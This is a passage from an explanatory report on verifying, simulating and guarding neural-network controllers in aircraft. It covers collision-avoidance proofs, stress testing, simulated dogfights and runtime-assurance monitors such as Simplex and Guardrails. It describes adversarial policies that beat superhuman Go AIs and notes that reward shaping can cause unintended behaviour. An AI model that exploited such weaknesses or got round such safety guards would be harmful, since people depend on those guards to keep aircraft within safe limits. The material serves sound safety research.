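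They also searched backwards from collisions, so that the computer could ignore states that never lead to one. The search begins with every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation. It divides these states into groups and works out where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the drone's last turn. It then runs the networks on the rounded earlier states and keeps those in which a network would have ordered that turn.

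The search repeats this step until it runs out of earlier states or reaches one in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. In the first case, the system can never reach that group of collisions. In the second, the search has found a path from a safe distance to a collision, which Bak and Tran then replayed on the original networks without rounding. If the networks avoided the collision, Bak and Tran made the rounding finer and searched again.

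The assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Even so, the search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks failed in the same encounters.

In one of these encounters, the drone was flying slowly. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone could not get out of the way in time. In another, the intruder was catching up from behind and the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path. The system turned the drone back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In a third, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees,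 which are two numbers for the same direction. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the error.

Since many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for fast drones only. They succeeded for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. This range has little practical use because the standards limit ground speed to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). The proof also applies only to the system with rounding, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks, although Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the gaps. When they tried drone speeds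 of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found that the original networks led to a collision at 964.

They also tested how well random simulation would have found these failures, running 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 batches in which the vertical separation was shrinking. They spread the starting states evenly over the whole operating range.

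| | Same altitude | Vertical separation shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe cases per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in any unsafe simulation (feet per second) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest drone in an unsafe case from the backward search (feet per second) | 882 | 964 |

At a rate of 0.07 unsafe cases per batch, a team that ran a single batch would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding none. A large simulation can therefore easily miss a failure that a systematic search finds in a minute. These rates don't measure the risk in real traffic, where some encounters are much more common than others.

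### Proofs without a time limit

Many closed-loop methods can only cover a limited period because their approximation errors grow with every step (*Vancomycert*, 2026). *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids this problem by using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Researchers can use it to prove that a general rule is safe for an unlimited time, and then to check that a network always obeys the rule.

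Suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop closing the gap. A safe rule would permit any acceleration that leaves enough room to brake at the next decision. A car that follows this rule and starts with enough room will have enough at every later decision. Logicians call a condition that persists like this an invariant. The remaining step is to prove that the network chooses a permitted action whenever the invariant holds. This is an open-loop property, but proving it guarantees closed-loop safety with no time limit.

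Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight networks for vertical advisories, using a rule that earlier work had proved safe. They assumed that the intruder was in level flight. The two networks used when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend" passed, and verification took about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe, and the program listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of dangerous inputs for each. In one case, a network reversed a climb into a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. Julian and Kochenderfer's successful proof covered smaller networks and only the states that an encounter could reach from its start.

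The two successful proofs cover less than they appear to. They exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, so a network that gives that advisory when it should order a climb could still pass. When Teuber and colleagues also allowed the intruder to climb or descend, even a partial search found dangerous advisories from both networks.

### Checking a network against its table

Christensen and colleagues took on the easier task of ensuring that the compressed system gives the same advisory as the original table. They ran each network at every grid point and recorded corrections for its mistakes in a small table, which they call a safety net. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point and uses the network only if the safety net has no correction for that point. The system therefore gives the right advisory at every grid point even with a poor network, though a poor network needs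 a larger correction table.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for the same open-source systems that Julian and Kochenderfer had used. The horizontal networks were correct at 99.65 per cent of grid points and took up about 5 megabytes with corrections included. The vertical networks were correct at 97.77 per cent, but the corrections brought their total to about 234 megabytes, nearly twice what Julian and colleagues thought older avionics could hold. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage would reduce this to about 20 megabytes. The full ACAS Xu would be much harder to compress because each part of its table has about 22,000 times as many states as in the simplified horizontal system.

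To make the networks more accurate, they were trained to pick the best advisory without reproducing the scores of the others. The best advisory alone is enough when the state is known and there is one intruder. In other cases ACAS X needs all the scores, so this version of the safety net could not simply replace the table.

Matching the table also does not prove that the table prevents collisions. Its designers accepted some risk of collision in return for fewer alerts, and Teuber and colleagues note that earlier research had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe. A safety net preserves any such faults exactly, but certifiers can use it to establish clearly whether compression introduced new faults at the grid points.

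### What the proofs assume about the world

A proof has to rule out every collision that its assumptions allow, however unlikely. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore had to assume a narrower range of accelerations than the one in the model used to compute the table. That model can include stronger accelerations because it weighs the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of alerting. When Julian and Kochenderfer added position errors of up to 5 per cent to the horizontal system, the network analysis took about 100 times as long and the proof failed. In many cells, the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so they might alternate between the two until the aircraft collided.

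Opponents are a more basic problem. Julian and Kochenderfer note that their method can't guarantee safety against an intruder that is as fast and manoeuvrable as the protected aircraft, because the intruder can chase it into a collision. In civil aviation, it is reasonable to assume that the other pilot is not trying to collide. A proof about air combat would need to assume a limit on what the enemy can do, even though the enemy has a strong incentive to exceed it.

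Proof is even harder for networks that take camera images as input. Bak and Tran's rounding works because each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. With 100 possible values for each, there are 10 billion combinations. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10²³⁶ possible combinations. It is also hard to state what the proof should establish, since no formula defines which pictures contain an aircraft. Researchers usually prove only that small changes to one particular picture will not change its label. Teuber and colleagues note that such proofs sometimes scale to hundreds of thousands of ReLU nodes but cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The largest network for which they proved a property over the full input range had 270 ReLU nodes.

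Newer closed-loop methods are also tested on fairly small controllers. For example, *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a car-following network with five layers of 20 nodes. It also replaces the continuous motion of its test systems with discrete time steps.

Defenders of formal verification can reply that the network choosing manoeuvres can be small and need not process images, because a separate system can turn camera images into positions and speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer's test with 5 per cent errors shows how a proof can allow for that system's mistakes. But someone still has to establish that the errors stay below 5 per cent, and for a camera in bad weather that may be harder than the proof.

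A stronger defence of verification is that it is useful even when the proof fails. Bak and Tran's collisions happened with perfect sensors and aircraft that followed commands, so nobody can dismiss them as the result of unrealistic conditions. Developers can retrain the networks using the dangerous regions that Teuber and colleagues listed. Clavière and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state that they could not prove safe.

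A regulator cannot tell from any of this how often a dangerous state would occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) partly addresses this by calculating upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates an open-loop property. These limits depend on how likely each input is, which has to be estimated from data about real encounters.

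## Simulation: rare collisions and simulated air combat

To estimate how often dangerous encounters will happen, engineers need to know how aircraft behave near each other. Most of this information comes from radar records.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

An encounter model is a statistical model that generates realistic encounters between aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain how US researchers built one from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The researchers found the encounters in the tracks, extracted variables such as altitude and speed, and fitted two Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on the others. The first network generates the starting positions and speeds. The second generates each later moment from the one before, producing complete flight paths. The dependencies matter because aircraft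 fly faster at high altitude, so a model that chose altitude and speed separately would produce encounters that don't occur in real flight.

When both pilots are in contact with air traffic control, the model generates the two paths together, because a controller's instructions often affect both. Otherwise it generates them separately. New types of aircraft may have too few tracks to learn from, so designers have to rely on expert judgement.

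In a Monte Carlo simulation, engineers generate a large number of random encounters and count the near mid-air collisions. Running the simulation with and without a collision avoidance system gives the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both pilots follow its advisories. In the Boston radar records, pilots rarely responded as TCAS assumes, so the benefit in service is probably smaller than the 62-fold estimate.

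A risk ratio is usually more reliable than either of the probabilities in it. If the model produces twice as many dangerous encounters as real traffic, both probabilities double and the ratio stays the same. Errors that affect only one of the probabilities, such as a wrong assumption about how pilots respond to advisories, distort the ratio.

The result also depends on the mix of encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* gives official US results for TCAS and a late version of ACAS X on three sets of simulated encounters:

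| Encounters in the set | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, TCAS | Same, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.96 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| 75.2 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

ACAS X was safer in all three sets, but the improvement was much larger in the smallest, where near mid-air collisions were far more common. Quoting a figure from such a table without saying which encounters it covers can therefore mislead readers.

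### Importance sampling

Plain Monte Carlo simulation becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If 2 encounters in 10,000 end in a near mid-air collision, a million runs will produce about 200, and the random error in the estimate will be about 7 per cent. If the probability is one in a billion, the same precision takes 200 billion runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Suppose near mid-air collisions happen only after a sudden manoeuvre by the intruder. Such manoeuvres occur in 1 encounter in 1,000, and 1 in 100 of them ends in a near mid-air collision, so the true probability is 1 in 100,000. An engineer who runs 10,000 ordinary simulations has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no near mid-air collisions.

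The engineer now changes the simulation so that half of the 10,000 runs contain a sudden manoeuvre. About 50 runs will end in a near mid-air collision. The engineer weights each one by the manoeuvre's real probability divided by its simulated probability, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated probability is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs to produce 50 such events.

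The method can give a very inaccurate estimate if the engineer has misjudged which encounters are dangerous. Suppose encounters without a sudden manoeuvre also lead to a near mid-air collision 1 time in 100,000, which doubles the true probability. The 5,000 runs without a manoeuvre have only a 5 per cent chance of including one of these events, so the estimate will usually be half the true value, and the results won't show the error. If one does occur, its weight is about 2, and the estimate comes out roughly ten times too high. The cross-entropy method depends less on the engineer's judgement because it adjusts the simulation over several rounds towards the encounters that proved dangerous, but it can't adjust towards a danger that no round has produced.

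### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely ways a system can fail, without estimating how often it will. The search is itself a Markov decision process (MDP), but here reinforcement learning controls the random events, such as a turn by the intruder, while the collision avoidance system responds as usual. The reward for each event is the logarithm of its probability. A near mid-air collision adds a large bonus, and a run that ends without one receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

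Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. A path that needs three events with a probability of 0.1 each scores −6.9 before the bonus. A path that needs one event with a probability of 0.00001 scores −11.5, so the search ranks the first path higher even though more things have to go wrong.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X. The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 starting points with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. The search steered every encounter towards a collision, so these figures are not failure rates. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft.

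Some of the failures with three aircraft came from the systems' coordination messages. These messages pass between two aircraft at a time, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally, that aircraft flies level while the others climb or descend around it. In these failures, all three received conflicting messages, and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

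The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed. One search from 2,700 starting points found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed. A second search from the same number of starting points found 39 on which only TCAS failed. Some of the ACAS X failures resulted from the late alerts described earlier, which leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

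A search that finds no failure may have missed one. The simulator also left out some causes of failure, since it modeled sensors without errors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. Flight tests can expose such gaps. Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to check and update its simulation tools.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

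Air combat researchers use simulation to train policies as well as test them, because reinforcement learning needs far more fights than anyone could fly. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, tried this approach in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that ended in August 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight teams developed programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun fights. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a set of practice opponents.

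Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its program then fought a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew with a virtual reality headset. The program won all five fights, mainly by shooting very accurately as the two aircraft first met. Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. A program with only a 55 per cent chance of winning each fight would win all five about 5 per cent of the time. The pilot also survived longer in the last fight after changing tactics.

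*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated gun that did damage without firing bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of the aircraft's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3000 − d)/2500, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0 at 3,000.

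The simulator rewarded only damage, and an untrained program might never aim well enough to do any. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, therefore added rewards for useful intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. For example, two of their policies received a penalty of (θ/180)^(4/9), where θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. The penalty for an error of 1.8 degrees is 0.13, whereas it would be 0.01 if it were proportional to the angle. This pushed the policies to correct even small aiming errors during training.

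DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping can encourage unintended behaviour and prevent a program from finding better tactics. To train the best of their practice opponents, they combined gradually harder tasks with self-play, in which each new version of a program fights stored copies of earlier versions.

Lockheed Martin's program had two levels. The lower level had three policies that could each fly the aircraft, sending 50 commands per second to its controls. One had learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two had learned to shoot from any direction, including head-on, but one of them put more weight on close shots, which do the most damage. Ten times a second, a fourth policy at the upper level selected which of the three should fly.

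In 300 test fights, the version that entered the final won 191 and lost 57, compared with 157 wins and 105 losses for the first version. The opponents were the first version and the two shooting policies, which the team chose because they resembled its rivals' earlier entries. The version in the final also beat a weapons course graduate 5-0.

Every program in the contest received its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this "perfect state information" was unrealistic. The human pilot's display provided similar information, which made the comparison fairer. But the fight was still easier than a real one, in which a fighter has to find and track its opponent with imperfect sensors while the opponent tries to avoid detection.

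### From simulator to aircraft

Pope and colleagues found that changing the computer could change the outcome of a simulated fight. Given the same input, the same network produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. At 50 commands per second, these differences built up until some wins became losses. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training, but a real aircraft differs from its simulation by much more than one part in a million.

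More recent simulations cover fights beyond visual range, in which aircraft detect each other by radar and fire missiles from many kilometres away. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open simulator for fights with up to ten aircraft on each side. In its standard tests, the policy chooses every 0.4 seconds from 4,050 combinations of heading, altitude, speed and whether to fire. A separate controller, designed for each type of aircraft, turns the choice into movements of the control surfaces.

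Sun and Tan trained a policy only on a simulated F-16 and then used it to fly four other types of aircraft without retraining. With a controller adapted to each aircraft, the policy won an average of 45.5 per cent of its fights, so its tactics were still of some use in the other aircraft. Engineers can adapt a controller to differences they have measured, but a simulator may also have errors they have not noticed.

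Simulated air combat also differs from real combat in its sensor data. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) notes that even the US Air Force's experimental AI-flown F-16, covered in the next section, receives its opponent's state as ready-made data, possibly fewer than 100 numbers. Operational sensors could produce megabits of data per second, including false threat warnings and ambiguous radar measurements. Search, a test pilot, argues that developers need simple simulators they can change quickly as sensors and adversaries change.

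### Opponents trained to win

Simulated opponents have improved, but researchers still choose which opponents the AI fights. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, trained teams of aircraft under gradually harder conditions and achieved higher win rates than standard methods. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) simulates F-16s with missiles, guns and countermeasures. Its best method destroyed the opponent in 95 per cent of easy fights and 77 per cent of hard ones. The opponents did not learn during training or testing, so these scores do not measure performance against an enemy who adapts.

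A policy can beat many strong opponents and still have a weakness that another opponent could exploit. A rock-paper-scissors program that always plays rock will beat any number of opponents who favour scissors but lose to one who plays paper. An adversarial policy is a policy trained to beat a particular program.

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The adversary was not good at Go, but it won over 97 per cent of their games by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. This worked because KataGo misjudged how vulnerable the ring was. The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

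Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first added examples of the attack to KataGo's training. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training, the adversary won 92 per cent of games. That training took only 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence.

The second defence trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained without access to the earlier rounds, beat the final version in 81 per cent of games with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing. It won less often when KataGo searched more possible moves. The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, but the new program was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

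*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar results outside Go. Its adversaries learned to win more than half the time against every policy tested, including those from "league" training, which uses a varied group of opponents. League training still made most policies harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent.

These results could overstate the danger to air forces, because the adversaries in Go had unlimited practice against an exact copy of the target, and a military can try to keep its software secret and update it often. However, the original attack also worked on programs that the adversary had never practised against, so an enemy might succeed by training on a substitute. Go should also be easier to defend than air combat, since both players see the whole board and have a limited number of legal moves. The Go results are not direct evidence of how vulnerable a combat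 policy would be, but developers could find out by training adversaries against it before it enters service.

Even a long search for an opponent that can beat a policy can't prove that none exists. Simulations of civil collisions have a firmer basis than those of air combat, because radar data show how ordinary pilots fly and few of them are trying to defeat the system. Regulators can therefore use simulation to compare the risks of TCAS and ACAS X in known kinds of traffic. An air force has no comparable record of how an enemy would fight a policy the enemy had studied, so a simulated win rate mainly shows how the policy performs against the opponents its developers chose.

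## Runtime assurance: a verified guard around an unverified controller

Engineers who can't prove that a policy is safe can still put a guard between it and the aircraft, an approach called runtime assurance. The guard is simple enough to verify. It checks each command during flight and corrects or replaces any that would bring the aircraft too close to a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guard doesn't become harder to verify as the policy becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when they update the policy.

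### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), by Sha, one of its originators, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is proved correct. A small verified program prevents the fast one from adding, deleting or changing any items, then checks that its list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

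Flight commands are hard to check because often nobody can say which one is right. Simplex instead checks whether a simple backup controller could still recover the aircraft after the command, which is easier. The main controller, which is capable but unverified, flies the aircraft as long as recovery is possible. When a monitor detects that the aircraft is about to leave the region from which the backup can recover it, a switching rule gives control to the backup. The rule also determines when the main controller gets control back.

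Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Boeing wrote sophisticated new control software for it and added a second controller based on the 747's, which airlines had used for over 25 years. When the new software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle.

The guarantee fails if a fault in the complex software can corrupt or delay the simple software. Neural networks increase this risk because they usually run on large general-purpose operating systems and their response times vary. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a network and its guard on the same chip but in isolated virtual machines, to protect the guard from crashes and cyberattacks affecting the network. The monitor can switch to the backup when the network's answer is late or the situation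 is dangerous. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover, which are much simpler to control than an aircraft.

In the original Simplex design, engineers also have to trust the backup controller. Mehmood et al. (2021) removed the need to trust the backup, though the monitor must still be correct. In their version, the backup proposes a sequence of commands meant to lead to safety, and the monitor checks the sequence before relying on it. If a later proposal fails the check, the system carries out the last sequence that passed.

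### How late a guard can act

A guard that waited until the aircraft reached a limit would be too late, because a diving aircraft needs room to pull up. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, so that it descends at 100 metres per second. The backup is a pull-up with a net acceleration of 4 g, or about 39 metres per second squared. (The pilot would feel about 5 g, which is also the strength of the pull-up in the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system.) The aircraft follows an arc of a circle with radius

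r = v²/a = 200²/39.2 ≈ 1,020 metres.

An aircraft pulling out of a 30° dive along an arc of radius r loses r(1 − cos 30°) of altitude before it is level, or about 137 metres for a radius of about 1,020 metres. If half a second passes before the pull-up begins, it loses another 50 metres. The guard must therefore act about 187 metres above the altitude floor.

If a human supervisor took two seconds to respond, the aircraft would descend 200 metres before the pull-up began, so the supervisor would have to notice the danger about 337 metres above the floor. The guard can wait 1.5 seconds longer, and in that time the policy might pull up by itself. A human supervisor would therefore have to interrupt some dives that would have ended safely.

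*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard called Guardrails that makes this kind of prediction continuously. Its designers first write each limit as a safety function h, which is zero or more when the aircraft is within the limit. For an altitude floor, h is the aircraft's altitude minus the floor's. With several limits, h is the smallest of their safety functions.

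The designers then choose a backup manoeuvre and a backup set, which is a small set of states in which the aircraft can remain safely. A second function, s, is zero or more inside this set. Let x₀ be the current state and x_T the state that the computer predicts after T seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The safety margin m is the smallest of the values

h(x₀), …, h(x_T), s(x_T).

If m is zero or more, the aircraft could fly the backup from its current state without breaking a limit and would end in a state known to be safe.

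In the dive example, the backup set is level flight at or above the floor. When the aircraft is 300 metres above the floor, the lowest point of its predicted pull-up is 113 metres above the floor, so m is 113. At 187 metres, m is zero. At 150 metres, m is −37, which means the aircraft is still above the floor but this backup can no longer keep it from going below.

The states with a margin of zero or more form an invariant, like the safe braking rule described earlier, because the backup can always keep the aircraft within them. The guard enforces this invariant during flight, so it works even with a network that would fail a proof like the one by Teuber and colleagues.

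The choice of backup determines how much room the guard needs. In the flight tests of Guardrails, the backup was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. The turn's radius is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 4.1 kilometres, so an aircraft heading straight for a boundary must start turning at least that far away. A 75-degree bank reduces the distance to 1.1 kilometres but subjects the pilot to almost 4 g.

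### Switching, correcting and blending

A Simplex guard replaces the main controller's command completely. Near the edge of the safe region, it may switch rapidly back and forth between the main controller and the backup, which engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out the machinery that moves the controls. Designers can prevent it by keeping the backup in control until another condition is met, such as a clear path ahead, but this delays the main controller's return.

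Another type of guard changes each command as little as possible. It uses a control barrier function, which is a safety function h that obeys a rule about how fast it may fall. In a simple version, the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The aircraft may approach the limit, but it must slow down as it gets closer. Suppose a drone can change its vertical speed instantly and α is 0.5 per second. It may descend at up to 50 metres per second when it is 100 metres above the floor, but at only 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres above. If its controller requests a descent of 20 metres per second, the guard allows this at 100 metres and reduces it to 5 at 10 metres.

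A jet can't change its vertical speed instantly, so in some states no available command would satisfy the rule. Designers can solve this by applying the rule to the predicted backup path, but this takes much more computation. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft model with eight state variables, for which the computer has to solve 72 differential equations at every step and then search for the permitted command closest to the requested one. The paper notes that certification rules may exclude such searches during flight.

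Guardrails avoids the search by blending the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command.

The blending weight λ is e^(−βm) when the margin m is positive, and 1 when it is zero or less. The constant β determines how early the guard begins to intervene. Suppose β is 0.01 per metre and the aircraft is in the same 30-degree dive. At 487 metres above the floor, the margin is 300 metres and λ is 0.05, so the pilot has almost full control. At 257 metres, λ is 0.5. If the pilot requests 1 g and the backup requests 5 g, the guard commands 3 g. At 187 metres, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. Since the backup never makes the margin negative, no command from the pilot can force the aircraft past the limit if the aircraft behaves like the model.

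Blending can make the aircraft oscillate when the pilot and the backup give opposing commands. As the backup moves the aircraft away from the limit, λ falls, and the pilot's command pushes it back towards the limit. In a simulation by van Wijk and colleagues, an aircraft flying along a boundary at 200 metres per second rolled repeatedly from side to side.

Their solution is to calculate the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier rule, which takes 24 equations and no search. In simulation, the aircraft flew smoothly along the boundary. But the method can only mix the two commands, so it sometimes changes the pilot's command more than necessary.

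### Tests on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane. The tests covered 14 scenarios in five flights. A human pilot supplied all the commands that Guardrails had to correct, and deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits every time, but slightly exceeded some g-load limits.

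In the g-load test, the permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g, and the pilot pulled back hard enough to request much more. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load exceeded this limit by a fraction of a g. The designers had enforced the limit by capping the command instead of predicting the aircraft's response, which was more complicated than their model assumed.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The blending weight stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. While the pilot pushed against the floor, the aircraft moved gently up and down. The researchers could have reduced this motion by giving the pilot less control near the limits, but they preferred not to. They also report that Guardrails began intervening relatively far from the floor.

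To test the position limit, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, an invisible boundary around the permitted airspace. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the geofence, and the pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards it. With λ close to 1, these commands had little effect. The last tests combined all three kinds of limit, and in one the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits for ten minutes.

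Fourteen successes don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If each test had an independent one-in-six chance of failure, the guard would pass all 14 about 8 per cent of the time. On the other hand, a pilot trying to break the limits tests a guard much harder than ordinary flying does.

The mathematical guarantee is the same whether a person or a neural network gives the commands, but the flight test results depend partly on which it is. A network might reverse its commands many times a second, which could make a simple model of the aircraft less accurate. Some guards are designed specifically for learned controllers. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), for example, a learned policy adds corrections to a conventional controller, and a filter limits the size of those corrections and how far and fast the control surfaces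 can move.

In April 2026, the Air Force ran a test programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS on the X-62A. Engineers installed an AI agent from an outside supplier and tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an official Air Force account. A U.S. Air Force photo caption dates one of the test missions to 29 April. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that the programme ran alongside AI-flown interceptions, which the next section covers. Kohler does not report how often the rules intervened or whether the aircraft broke a limit, so the account does not show how well the rules work.

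### The limits of guards

A guard can fail if its model of the aircraft is inaccurate, even when it acts at the height the model gives. If the aircraft in the dive example achieves a net pull-up of only 3 g, it loses 182 metres in the pull-up instead of 137. A guard that acts at 187 metres will then let it descend 45 metres below the floor. Guardrails models the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues defend such simplifications by citing theory and successful experiments with drones and legged robots. Their own model also left out changes in airspeed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. They suggest limiting pitch angle and the wing's angle to the airflow to prevent this.

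Designers can allow for errors in the model by making the guard act earlier. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a method for proving that a backup set is safe for every value of an uncertain quantity within a stated range. In the dive example, a guard that allowed for any pull-up between 3 and 4 g would have to act at 232 metres. Someone still has to show that the real aircraft stays within the range, and a wider range leaves the main controller less room to fly.

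Sensor errors have similar effects. An altimeter that reads 50 metres too high makes the guard act 50 metres too low. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a faulty navigation system could cause automatic ground collision avoidance to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The collision avoidance system therefore does not activate when it detects a fault in equipment it depends on, which prevents such accidents but leaves the pilot unprotected. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) warns that when neural networks interpret the sensor data, their uncertainty carries over into the description of the world that later safety checks use.

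Limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, one existing design deals with the more critical danger first and may let the aircraft cross the geofence. Guardrails can enforce both limits with a single backup because a level turn takes the aircraft away from the geofence without losing altitude. Other combinations of limits may have no single manoeuvre that satisfies them all.

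An aircraft can also stay within all its limits and still fail to do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that guards have mainly protected the vehicle. Its guard also checks whether a self-driving vehicle that follows a command could still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers need some confidence in the main controller to begin with, and that a guard should add to it.

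All these guards need limits that designers can write as measurable boundaries. A minimum altitude is easy to write this way because an altimeter measures altitude. It is harder to write a limit for the lawfulness of a target, which can depend on whether a person is a civilian or whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures either of these. A guard could stop a weapon from firing into an area that a commander has marked as forbidden, but it could not determine whether a target outside that area was lawful.

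Choosing a backup for a weapon is also hard. Holding fire avoids hitting the wrong target, but it is unsafe for a ship under missile attack. Fighter aircraft have a similar problem, because level flight is safe in empty sky but not with an enemy close behind.

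## Flight tests of learned pilots in fighter aircraft

Since December 2022, policies trained in simulators, which test teams call agents, have flown full-size fighter aircraft, usually with a pilot on board who could take over. The flights show how agents perform with a real airframe, real delays and, in some tests, real sensors, but air forces publish only part of what they find.

### The first AI dogfights

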